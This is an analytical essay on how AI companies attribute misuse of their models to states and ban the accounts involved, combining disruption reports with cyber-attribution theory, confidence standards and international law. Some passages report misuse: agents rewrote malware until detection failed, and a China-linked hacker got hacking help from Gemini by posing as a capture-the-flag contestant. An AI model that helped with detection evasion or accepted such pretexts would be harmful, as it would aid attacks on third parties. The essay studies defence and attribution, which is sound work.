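# Attributing the misuse of AI models to states, and what account bans can do about it

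## State-linked accounts and how AI companies act against them

Companies that run large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, look for customers who use the models for hacking, covert propaganda, surveillance or fraud, and close the accounts they find. Some of these customers work for governments. Since February 2024 the companies have published accounts of such cases, usually called disruption reports, in which they describe what the users did, announce the bans, and often name a country, an intelligence service or a contractor as responsible.

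A provider is a company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it. In an account ban, a provider closes an account or cuts off a whole organisation's access. The security industry calls the people who are banned threat actors, and calls a reasoned judgement about who is responsible for an activity attribution. "State-linked" covers a military unit, a firm that a ministry pays, and a volunteer who takes the government's side. Providers have their own terms for these degrees of connection (state-affiliated, state-sponsored, state-nexus, state-aligned), so a reader has to check which one applies in a given case.

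### Ways of reaching a model, and what the provider sees

What a provider can learn about a user depends on how the user reaches the model. The simplest way is through a chat website or app, where the provider holds both the user's sign-up details and their conversations. Business customers can sometimes arrange for the provider to keep no prompts or answers, which is called zero data retention. OpenAI does not offer this on its consumer plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

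Programs access a model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer for billing. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of prompts, responses and the output of its automatic classifiers for up to 30 days to catch abuse, according to its developer page *Your data*. It leaves content out of these logs for customers approved for zero data retention. OpenAI does not class account information and usage statistics as customer content, so it presumably still knows who pays and how much they use.

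Longer records help because a single request seldom reveals an attacker. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a person who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question. Anthropic concluded that it had to keep more data. According to its *Covered Models*, since June 2026 it has by default retained prompts and answers on its strongest models for at least 30 days, wherever customers buy them, with a temporary exception for eligible customers.

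Large customers disliked this, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative. Customers may store the records in their own cloud account. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of traffic, and any alert goes to the customer's staff, with no review by Anthropic employees. This protects a bank's secrets, but if a foreign intelligence service obtains one of the bank's keys, the bank's security team will see the alert, while Anthropic's investigators, who could compare it with other cases, may not.

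A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, is a program that reads files, writes software and runs commands on the user's behalf. It sends the results of each step to the model, which chooses the next one, so the provider receives a record of the work itself as well as the user's questions about it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presumably draws on such records for its detailed account of a group of Chinese-speaking hackers. The group ran thirteen data-collecting agents on a schedule and made thousands of calls to a decompiler (a tool that turns finished software back into readable code) to look for flaws in network equipment.

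Many firms rent models through a cloud company instead. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through Amazon Bedrock, and it does much of the policing there. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review whatever the classifiers flag, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. AWS does not share the traffic it keeps with the model's maker, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the terms or ignores its questions. Some makers require human review as a condition of access, but AWS does the reviewing. A hacking group that uses several routes could therefore leave traces at two or three companies, none of which would have all the evidence.

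Other users buy access from a reseller, authorised or not, or use a stolen API key, so the provider sees somebody else's account. In every case, the provider can see only what happens on its own service. Anthropic can watch people plan a propaganda campaign and write the material, often before any of it is published. Once the campaign is live, Anthropic depends on public sources, other platforms' data and press reports, as outside researchers do.

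### Three questions

Most of the rules AI providers set are about what users do. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes cases of hacking, covert propaganda, spying on people, fraud, and work on biological or conventional weapons. It also covers distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Other rules are about where users are. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, so the people behind three Iranian propaganda accounts had to evade that rule to register, using foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from.

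A few rules are based on who the user is. In *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), Microsoft committed to act whenever it detects a known state hacking group or crime syndicate on its AI services, for instance by disabling the accounts, regardless of what the group is using them for.

An investigator with a suspicious account in front of them has three things to settle, and the writers of disruption reports often settle them in a single sentence:

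- Does this use break the rules?
- Do these accounts belong to one actor?
- Who is that actor?

An AI provider can often tell from a conversation alone whether an account has broken its rules. To show that several accounts form a cluster, meaning that they are the work of one actor, identified or not, it needs something the accounts share, such as a server, a script or a habit. To name the actor, it usually needs facts from outside its own service.

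An AI company can act against misuse without knowing who is responsible. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes PROMPTFLUX, experimental malware that sent requests to Google's Gemini model for code that would help it evade antivirus software. The file names resembled those that profit-seeking criminals use, but Google did not know who had written the malware. Google still disabled the assets involved.

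Anthropic traced a Bangladeshi fake-news operation to one person in Gaibandha District, who ran it through 29 Claude accounts and used a custom program to request fabricated stories in fixed batches. The stories favoured the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic banned the accounts, although it found no proof that the party had directed or paid for the work.

A company can also identify who operated an account without learning who they were working for. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites, all on shared hosting, to a single Claude account and from there to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. It could not establish which customers had commissioned the articles, although their slant suggested someone with a stake in the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda. It found no evidence that any government was involved. In the case of the Chinese-speaking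 group mentioned above, Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan and said some of their collection work matched state intelligence priorities. It named no government body behind them, so its use of the terms "espionage" and "Chinese-speaking" does not amount to an accusation against the Chinese state.

A provider can normally close an account once it knows that the use breaks its rules. It needs to know who the user is and whom the user works for before it publicly accuses a state, and analysts are supposed to attach a confidence level (low, medium or high) to that judgement. Sometimes the decision to ban also depends on who the user is. Google described a China-linked hacker who got help from Gemini by posing as a contestant in a capture-the-flag competition, a hacking game that people play for practice. Google pointed out that the same requests would have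 been harmless from a real contestant. When requests are that ambiguous, the user's identity is part of the evidence that a rule has been broken, and a mistake about it can lead to a wrongful ban.

### From a tip to a ban: one case

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists the team's work in order as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Only attribution has the condition "where the evidence allows". The influence section of the September 2026 report instead puts the ban before the attribution.

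A case from the Central African Republic went through the whole sequence. It was detected through an outside tip from All Eyes on Wagner, an INPACT project that investigates the Russian mercenary organisation Wagner.

Anthropic's investigators then found that the account's user, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, was using Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that, according to All Eyes on Wagner, Wagner had created and funded since 2017. The user told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French points into the stories and to remove signs that a machine had written them. Claude also drafted employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and recommended which staff to keep and which to dismiss. The user also asked it to name real people as militants so that the security forces would target them. Claude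 refused, and the user turned to stories with anonymous sources instead.

Anthropic linked the user to Politology, the influence branch of Wagner and its successor Africa Corps, and judged that the person was Politology's local media coordinator. It added that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, is assessed to have taken control of Politology in late 2023, and called the operation Russian state-directed. This conclusion depends on separate judgements linking the account to the person, the person to Politology, and Politology to the SVR, and it is no more certain than the weakest of them. Anthropic published little of its evidence for the link to Politology. It said that outside reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved, but that reporting came from the organisations behind the original tip, which makes the confirmation less independent than it sounds.

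Anthropic removed the account and the organisation it belonged to, then built automatic detectors for the same pattern of behaviour. It could have taken these steps whether or not the SVR was involved. The user had forged ministry documents, and a private radio producer who did the same would presumably have lost their account too.

### Who publishes, and since when

This order was reversed in the first report about named state hacking groups, where Microsoft was already tracking the groups before OpenAI found their accounts. On 14 February 2024, the two companies announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five groups. Microsoft had observed activity on infrastructure that it associated with known hackers and passed its findings to OpenAI, which searched for matching use of its own service.

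| Group | State link, according to Microsoft and OpenAI | Main uses of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal Typhoon | China, state-affiliated | Research on companies and security tools, scripts, likely phishing text |
| Salmon Typhoon | China, state-affiliated | Translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies, coding help |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, connected to the Revolutionary Guard | App and web code, phishing text, ways for malware to avoid detection |
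| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on the region, known software flaws, phishing drafts |
| Forest Blizzard | Russia, military intelligence (GRU Unit 26165) | Satellite and radar research, basic scripting |

Much of this is what any student or office worker might ask for. Forest Blizzard's questions about satellite protocols look suspicious mainly because of who asked them. These are the clearest cases in which the user's identity was a large part of the reason for a ban.

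OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed that the models had not helped hackers much. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described the benefit as "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI offered. Microsoft had seen no significant attacks using the models it monitored, and compared the attackers' use of AI to the use of any other productivity tool.

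OpenAI next reported on propaganda in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), which said that its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. It published an update in October 2024 and another report in February 2025. In the February report, it wrote only that two sets of users "appear to originate from China", a much more cautious claim than naming a unit. Google published its first analysis of Gemini misuse in January 2025 and found that attackers were becoming more productive but not gaining new abilities. Anthropic began publishing its reports in March 2025.

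The tone of company reports changed towards the end of 2025. In November, Google described malware that queried a language model while running on a victim's machine, and Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about a group it called Chinese state-sponsored. Google published further reports in February, May, September and November 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, two years after the company's first such report, noted that threat actors may use several companies' models at different stages of one operation.

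The 2026 reports describe agents carrying out much of an operation. In most of the hacking cases in Anthropic's September report, AI executed or coordinated the attack. One Russian espionage group, which Anthropic considers consistent with the group Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, used agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, to rewrite it until it went undetected. Google's September edition described a criminal who used a team of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours, CyberInsider reported. By November, Google placed the threat at "Stage 5", in which models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved (Mancini, 2026, *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, The Hill).

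According to Anthropic, people still choose the targets, review the stolen data and decide how to make money from it. Anthropic also warns that its cases are the most notable ones it found, not typical misuse, so the reports are a poor guide to how common such operations are. They are better evidence of what is possible. Anthropic concludes that a lone criminal with AI agents can now run the kind of campaign that once took a well-funded team, so its investigators no longer treat the sophistication of an attack as a reliable sign of who is behind it.

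## What the study of cyber attacks says a sound attribution needs

The sophistication of an attack used to be one of the stronger clues to who was behind it. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, exploited four or five software flaws that were unknown at the time, and its makers would have needed centrifuges of the same Iranian model to test it on. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) used such facts to show how the preparation behind an attack can shorten the list of suspects, in this case to a few governments. AI agents can now write attack code, but they can't supply equipment like centrifuges for testing it. Sophistication is therefore still a useful clue for the rarest attacks, but for ordinary break-ins investigators have to rely more on other evidence.

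Most of the theory about that other evidence dates from 2012 to 2018 and describes investigations that start from the victim's damaged computer. An AI provider starts with the attacker's account, and often the attacker's own words, and may never see the victim. Much of the theory still applies, but some clues become more valuable and others less.

### The machine, the person and the party responsible

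Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016) uses an invented case to show how many answers the question "who did it?" can have. An attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, has taken over Karen's computer from another one in Greece. The group's boss is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer complained to the boss of trouble with something at the San Francisco site, but they did not talk about hacking.

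An investigator could attribute this attack to machines (Karen's and the one in Greece), to a person (George), or to whoever is ultimately responsible. Server logs can lead investigators to the machines but can't prove that George was typing, because someone may have stolen his password. Greece, China, the crime group and Russia could each be ultimately responsible, and forensic work alone can't settle which one is, because the answer depends partly on what one thinks a state should answer for.

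Which answer matters depends on what the investigator wants to do. The administrator in San Francisco, whose files are disappearing, needs to block Karen's computer and can identify George later. A prosecutor needs to identify George. A government that wants to deter the next attack needs to identify the party behind George, because that party could hire somebody else.

For an AI provider, the account takes the place of the machine, and an account ban works at that level. When a hacker gets access through a reseller, the reseller's account is in Karen's position.

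Lin also describes a real investigation that covered all three levels. In 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it called APT1. Mandiant traced the group's machines to blocks of internet addresses in Shanghai and found that most of the remote-control sessions used a simplified Chinese keyboard setting. It pieced together several online personas from the email addresses the hackers had used to register web domains, though it was much less sure of the real names behind them. Then it identified a likely employer, Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The unit worked in the same part of Shanghai, recruited English speakers with the right computer skills, and had special fibre-optic lines from a state-owned telephone company. The group's victims were in industries China had declared strategic.

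Mandiant claimed high confidence in its attribution. It also said that if it was wrong, a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers must have been doing the same work for years right outside the unit's gates. Stating this rival explanation let readers judge for themselves how far-fetched it was. Mandiant was surer of the unit than of any individual's name, so an investigator can sometimes identify an organisation without first identifying the people in it.

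### Attribution by degrees

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, whereas the common view is that investigators either solve it or fail to. They divide the work into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts ask how the attack worked. At the operational level, they ask what kind of operation it was and build competing explanations. At the strategic level, they ask who is responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical level to the strategic, because a file can show how an intruder got in but seldom what the intruder wanted. More technical detail does not solve this problem, since an investigator may know everything about a piece of malware and still have little idea who ordered its use.

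A wider range of sources helps attribution, and Rid and Buchanan call this range the aperture. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US military and research networks that came to light in 1998. American investigators combined the forensic data with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had installed communications equipment. This evidence allowed them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that capable states will attribute attacks better than even the best companies.

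An AI provider cannot tap telephones or photograph buildings, but it can often read a user's instructions, drafts and complaints, which are more like an intercepted conversation than a server log. Rid and Buchanan assumed that private investigators would mostly lack this sort of evidence. A provider can use it to answer strategic questions directly, if the user is telling the truth.

Some popular clues are weak. According to the 2014 US indictment of five Chinese officers, their malware checked for instructions during Shanghai office hours, but not at lunch, at night or at weekends. In malware called Careto, the security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang that a foreigner would be unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan consider both kinds of clue easy to fake, but investigators still use them to support a theory they already have.

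Links to a real person are harder to fake. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike followed the nickname "cpyy" from registration records to a named man, and from there to his online photo album. The album showed military hats and a Shanghai office building that turned out to be the headquarters of another Chinese army unit. The registration records and the photographs came from different sources, and a forger would have had to prepare both in advance.

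Prejudice can also distort an attribution. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace an attack to local Shia activists and assume, without evidence, that Iran gave the orders. An AI company that sees Chinese-language prompts about a foreign ministry could likewise assume, without evidence, that the Chinese state is behind them. Rid and Buchanan recommend having someone outside the investigation challenge its conclusions and, in serious cases, having a second team redo the work.

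### How closely a state is involved

Asking who ordered an attack assumes that somebody gave an order. Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, argued that analysts had become fixated on finding the attacking machines, an approach that rarely worked, and that for policymakers "who is to blame?" can matter more than "who did it?". He wanted governments to hold countries responsible for major attacks that came from their territory or their citizens, and proposed a ten-step scale for how responsible a state is.

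| Step | What the government does |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Tries to stop it and can't |
| State-ignored | Knows about it and does nothing |
| State-encouraged | Cheers the attackers on as a matter of policy |
| State-shaped | Gives them some support |
| State-coordinated | Suggests details such as targets or timing |
| State-ordered | Tells outsiders to attack on its behalf |
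| State-rogue-conducted | Has lost control of its own staff, who attack without orders |
| State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and outsiders working together |

The scale is useful for reading disruption reports because a label such as "state-affiliated" or "state-aligned" could cover half of its steps. One government can also be at different steps for different activities. Lin, who shortens the scale to five steps, notes that a state might carry out espionage itself while forbidding destructive attacks.

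Healey's shortcut of blaming the country of origin suits governments, which can put pressure on each other, but it works poorly for an AI provider, since a connection may appear to come from a country only because the user rented a server there.

### What a company can use as evidence

On 31 July 2018, Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts that were running a covert influence campaign, but declined to name the people behind them. Alex Stamos, its chief security officer, explained why in an essay that Facebook (2018) published that day. He sorted the evidence for attribution into four kinds and applied each to the case.

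Political motive was the only one he thought companies should not discuss publicly. Judging whether a campaign serves a government's goals takes intercepted communications and human sources, which Facebook did not have.

Coordination between actors can be strong or very weak evidence. Two groups that hold the same unpublished stolen data are probably working together, but exchanges on a public forum may be coincidence. Facebook found that a known account of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company behind much of the 2016 election interference on the site, had been an administrator of one of the pages. It did not consider this enough for attribution, because genuine political groups had also interacted with IRA content.

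The group's methods also resembled the IRA's, but Facebook and others had described those methods in detail, so anybody could have copied them. Publishing a group's methods makes them less useful for identifying the group.

Stamos was most willing to make a public accusation based on technical traces such as internet addresses, if they supported high confidence and especially if a partner's independent information agreed. In this case the traces were not strong enough, and Facebook gave them to US law enforcement, which had more information of its own.

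The match Anthropic saw between the Hunan students' collection and state intelligence priorities is weak evidence by Stamos's standard. But that standard fits AI providers imperfectly, because Facebook had to guess at motives from posts, while an AI provider may have the user's own statement of whom the work is for. The statement could be false, but it is better evidence than a guess about who benefits.

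Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. In First Draft's interview *Facebook’s ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*, Stamos explained that a disinformation campaign uses a platform in the technically correct way, so it leaves no malware for independent researchers to take apart, and the company holds almost all the technical data. The same is true of most misuse of a chatbot.

The timing of a ban also affects the quality of the evidence. Chad Greene, Facebook's director of security, wrote that his team preferred to watch a sophisticated group until the investigation was turning up little new, but acted at once when someone might be in physical danger. A ban ends the observation and warns the user, so a provider that bans within hours limits the harm but will often know less about who was responsible.

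### Forged clues

In a false flag operation, the attackers plant evidence against somebody else. The best-known example in hacking is Olympic Destroyer, malware that wiped computers and knocked out the organisers' Wi-Fi and website around the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. Researchers found similarities to tools that North Korean, Chinese and Russian groups had used.

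Somebody had copied the Rich header in one component of Olympic Destroyer from a file by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Microsoft's programming tools leave this hidden block of data in the programs they build to record which versions of the tools were used. The exact match with the Lazarus file looked decisive, but Kaspersky's researchers found that the header was inconsistent with the rest of the program. It indicated tools from the late 1990s, while the code referred to a Windows component that did not exist then.

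That exposed the forgery but did not show who was responsible. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the Russian GRU's Unit 74455 over a series of attacks, including this one.

Kaspersky caught the forgery because a trace the forgers had planted contradicted one they had overlooked. An AI provider can look for the same kind of contradiction. A forger can easily write in Korean and work Pyongyang hours, but keeping up months of dull, consistent office work for a ministry takes so much effort that few would bother.

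Misleading evidence can also come from people who are not trying to frame anyone. A novelist may ask a model to act as a police analyst, and a security trainer may upload a mock intelligence report for a class. The provider's classifiers could mistake either for real police or intelligence work.

### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence analysts work under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive also known as ICD 203. It was issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The directive separates how likely something is from how confident analysts are in that judgment, two things that people confuse in everyday speech.

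Likelihood is the probability that something is true or will happen. Analysts choose from a fixed set of terms, each with a percentage range: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%).

Confidence depends on the number and quality of the sources behind a judgement, the soundness of the reasoning and how well the analysts understand the subject. Lin quotes definitions of three confidence levels from a US estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. High confidence generally means good information or a question that allows a solid answer, though the judgement may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means plausible information from credible sources that isn't good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means doubtful, fragmentary or poorly corroborated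 information.

Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. For example, they could write, "The bureau probably ran these accounts. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because..."

Researchers at the National Intelligence University (2024), which trains US intelligence staff, wrote in a 2019 paper, since released, that the original directive had never defined the confidence levels. Agencies defined them differently, and analysts seemed to settle on "moderate" for most products. The researchers also doubted that the scales for likelihood and confidence could be fully separated. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia, but it makes no sense to say with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because poor evidence can't justify near-certainty.

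Companies often write in their reports that "we assess with high confidence that" a group belongs to some agency, which is how Facebook described its finding about the IRA. A reader can't tell from this phrase whether the company thinks the claim is 80% or 99% likely. ICD 203 does not bind companies, and nothing obliges them all to mean the same thing by the phrase.

### A worked example with invented numbers

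Bayes' rule shows how much a clue should change an analyst's mind. It is simplest in the form of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (how common the clue is if the claim is true ÷ how common it is if the claim is false)

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and that 200 of them belong to state operators. Before the provider looks at any evidence, the odds that a given account belongs to a state operator are 200 to 999,800, or about 1 to 5,000.

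The user of one account writes in a certain language and is active during office hours in the matching country. This is true of 90% of state operators and 30% of everyone else, so it is three times as common among the operators. The user also connects through a VPN, as do 95% of the operators and 50% of the others, which gives a factor of 1.9. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 5,000 by 3 and by 1.9 gives odds of about 1 to 877 that the user is a state operator, or a probability of roughly 0.1%. The full profile fits 171 state operators and about 150,000 other people, so a provider that banned everyone it fits would nearly always ban the wrong person.

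Now the user uploads an internal police template, a blank form for reporting on people under surveillance. If one in 10 state operators does this and only one in 100,000 other users does, the upload multiplies the odds by 10,000, to about 11 to 1, and the probability rises to about 92%. This one document has moved the account from below ICD 203's "almost no chance" range to "very likely".

The result depends heavily on how often other people upload such a document. If forgery, role-play and research raise that rate tenfold, to one in 10,000, the factor falls to 1,000 and the probability to about 53%, a roughly even chance. An analyst who finds the two rates equally plausible should use their average, 5.5 in 100,000, which gives a probability of about 67%. Doubts about the evidence therefore lower the probability itself, which supports the National Intelligence University researchers' point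 that the two scales are not fully separable.

When a language is used mainly in one time zone, its speakers tend to work during that zone's day, so an account's office hours add very little once the analyst knows its language. Multiplying by three for each of the two clues would raise the 53% to 77% with almost no new evidence. The correct factor for a second clue is how much more common it is among state operators than among other users, comparing only accounts that already show the first clue.

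Lin makes the same point with radar. If several sets each detect a faint target in the same place, there is good reason to believe it is real, but only if the sets work independently. His real-world example is the Cheonan, a South Korean warship that sank in 2010. Investigators recovered torpedo parts that matched a North Korean sales brochure. They also learned that small North Korean submarines had left port two or three days before the sinking and returned two or three days after it. These findings were independent, because a mistake about the brochure would not have caused a mistake about the submarines.

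Forgery also makes clues depend on each other. Someone who takes the trouble to fake a police form will probably also write in the right language and keep the right hours. Those clues can therefore help distinguish a genuine police officer from an ordinary user, but not from a forger.

The starting odds matter as much as the clues. Suppose a partner company sends the provider a list of suspicious accounts, and one in five accounts on such lists usually turns out to belong to a state operator. The template then raises the probability to 99.6%, even at the lower factor of 1,000. This is one reason outside tips are so valuable to providers. But the analyst must not count a clue again if the partner already used it to draw up the list.

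*Honing Cyber Attribution* (Canfil, 2016) examines a related problem, wrongly naming states as sponsors. Canfil argues that states are likely to back hackers under much narrower conditions than people usually think, and that technical indicators should count against a state when those conditions are also present. In the example's terms, political context helps set the starting odds.

Rid and Buchanan warn that formal models of attribution can suggest more precision than the evidence has. That applies here, because a provider seldom finds out for certain who a user was and so would struggle to measure these rates. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows that the conclusion depends on a guess about how often innocent people upload police forms.

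### How much proof each decision needs

| Decision | Who makes it | What they have to establish | How sure they must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | The provider | The use broke the provider's rules | The provider sets its own standard |
| Intelligence assessment | Government analysts | Whatever the policymaker has asked | No minimum, but they must state how sure they are |
| Criminal case (United States) | A grand jury, then a trial jury | A particular person committed a particular crime | Probable cause to charge, beyond reasonable doubt to convict |
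| State responsibility | Other states, occasionally a court | The act was unlawful and was the state's own | No single agreed standard |

In the worked example, a provider could reasonably close the account at 92% if its rules forbid officials from doing such work. At 53%, it would do better to look at what the user did, as Facebook did with the 32 pages.

Lin argues that the confidence a government needs in an attribution depends on what it plans to do. A diplomatic protest requires less confidence than a military strike, and accusing a powerful country usually requires more than accusing an isolated one. Governments act on moderate or low confidence when waiting would be worse, and their analysts can use material that a court would exclude.

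A provider that names a state in a disruption report is in a similar position but faces fewer checks. Other agencies usually challenge the evidence behind a government assessment. Lin points out that private firms have no such process and that their reports also serve as marketing, which rewards speed. He thinks the firms' need to protect their reputations offers some safeguard. Florian Egloff and Max Smeets have analysed the decision whether to accuse a state in public, which has its own political aims, separately from the question of who did it.

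Lin thinks that critics who demand courtroom proof, as they often do, confuse a government's decision to blame a state with a court's verdict. When the US government blamed North Korea for the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, one security expert said that the evidence should have been good enough for a court. Part of that evidence reportedly came from equipment that US intelligence had already placed in North Korean networks, and the government could hardly show it to the public. Still, Lin accepts that governments will have to reveal more than they used to, because people no longer take their word for it.

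A criminal case is against individuals, so prosecutors normally need to identify the person at the keyboard but need not show that a state was involved. Economic espionage is an exception, because the US offence requires that the thief of a trade secret intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents (Eichensehr 2020). An indictment is also weaker evidence than it looks. A grand jury needs only probable cause, and officers of a foreign army rarely come to trial, so courts rarely test the allegations further.

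State responsibility is the hardest to show, because it needs both facts and a legal test. *The Attribution Problem and Cyber Armed Attacks*, by Finlay and Payne, explains that a state is responsible for an act only if the act is legally attributable to it. The usual reference is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, adopted in 2001. Under Article 4, whatever a state's organs do in that capacity counts as the state's act. Under Article 8, so does the conduct of private people or groups if they are in fact acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state in carrying it out.

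Courts have read "control" strictly. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had funded, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua and had even helped choose targets. But it held that the rebels' abuses were not American acts, because the United States had not had effective control of the operations in which they happened. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test of "overall control" over organised armed groups, but the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it for state responsibility in 2007. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States argued that sheltering terrorists was enough to make a state responsible. Lin considers it uncertain whether that idea extends to hackers.

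On Healey's scale, the bottom five steps would therefore probably fail the test. "State-ordered" should pass, and "state-coordinated" depends on how firm the state's suggestions were. The top three involve the state's own staff, and a state is generally responsible for officials who use their position to exceed their orders. A state does not become legally responsible for a volunteer propagandist's posts just because a ministry praises the volunteer or even gives them some money. To support a claim under Article 8, a provider would need something like the ministry's instructions for the particular campaign.

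The standard of proof is unsettled. The International Court of Justice has required "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest charges. But it allowed a victim state to rely more on circumstantial evidence in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about mines in Albanian waters, because the other side controlled the territory where the evidence was. Victims of hacking are often in the same position. In 2012 the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, proposed an international body to judge hacking cases, and Microsoft proposed another in 2016. Tran's *The Law of Attribution* sets out rules of evidence that a tribunal could borrow. Governments have been reluctant to let an outside body decide these cases or to share their intelligence with it.

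A police officer who uses a chatbot for surveillance work is the simplest case to attribute in law, because the officer belongs to a state organ and Article 4 requires no proof of instructions. It may be harder to show that the conduct was unlawful. Monitoring dissidents may violate human rights treaties, but Lin notes that international law has traditionally not limited espionage. A government could therefore be clearly responsible for much of the spying in disruption reports without having broken international law.

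## Linking accounts to known hacking groups

Disruption reports about hackers rarely address a state's legal responsibility. Investigators usually link an account to a group that security researchers already follow and have already tied to a country. When Google writes that APT42 used Gemini to research its targets, it is claiming that the account belongs to APT42 and that APT42 works for Iran. The claim about Iran rests on years of earlier research, so only the link between the account and the group is new.

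### Two routes to a name

Google can start with hacking groups it already tracks and look for them among the users of its own products. Its investigators follow state hackers through the servers, domains and email accounts that turn up in break-ins. It also owns Mandiant, which companies hire to clean up after an attack. For its January 2025 analysis of Gemini misuse, Google (2025) matched these groups' technical signals to activity on its platforms, then read their prompts, partly with the help of a language model. Microsoft used a similar method with OpenAI in February 2024.

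Later events sometimes confirm that an account was matched to the right group. UNC6418, a group that Google has not attributed to anybody, used Gemini to look for particular email addresses and login details. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group send phishing messages to all of those addresses, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence industry. A user wrongly matched to the group would be very unlikely to have researched its next victims. The evidence is weaker for Temp.HEX, a group based in China, which used Gemini to compile information on individuals in Pakistan. Its next campaign included similar targets there, but Google did not see it attack the people it had researched.

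A company that attributes accounts by matching them to known hacking groups mostly finds groups it already knows, and it repeats its old mistakes. If its analysts wrongly merged two groups in 2020, every account they match to the merged group in 2026 carries the error.

Anthropic does not have Google's archive of break-ins, so it usually starts with how someone uses Claude. Investigators notice the misuse, work out which accounts belong together and give the cluster a number with the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group. Then they look for a match in public reporting or ask other companies. Starting from misuse can reveal hackers nobody has described before. But a match with a published report is weaker evidence than a match with private records, because other hackers can read the report and copy what it describes.

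### How a number becomes a name

Google's labels for hacking groups come from Mandiant, and some reflect more certainty than others. When Mandiant's analysts cannot connect activity to a known group, they give it a number with the prefix UNC, for "uncategorised". As they learn more, they compare its servers, malware and habits with those of other clusters. They may then merge it with one of them or, if they know enough, give it its own designation. APT ("advanced persistent threat") is for groups that work for a government, and FIN is for groups that want money. TEMP marks a provisional name.

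Linking hackers to a known group can take a long time, even in a famous case. The hackers who got into US government networks through the software company SolarWinds were known as UNC2452 in December 2020. In April 2022, a year after the US government publicly blamed Russia's SVR for the hack, Mandiant merged UNC2452 into APT29, its name for the group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard.

The wording around a label matters as much as the label. These examples come from reports that Google published in February 2026 and May.

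| Label | How Google described the link | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| APT27 | Linked to China | Built software, with Gemini's help, to manage a network of relay devices |
| APT41 | Based in China; the activity is "likely associated" with it | Had Gemini convert code, fix errors and explain open-source tools |
| APT45 | North Korean | Sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test attack code |
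| UNC2814 | Suspected link to China | Told Gemini to act as a security expert and look for flaws in routers |
| UNC5673 | Linked to China, with "notable overlaps" with Temp.HEX | Used tools that pool accounts from several AI providers |
| UNC6418 | Unattributed | Looked up the accounts it later attacked |

In the APT41 case, Google is unsure whether the account belongs to the group, while in the UNC2814 case it is unsure whether the group belongs to China. Summarizing both cases as "Chinese hackers used Gemini" leaves out this difference.

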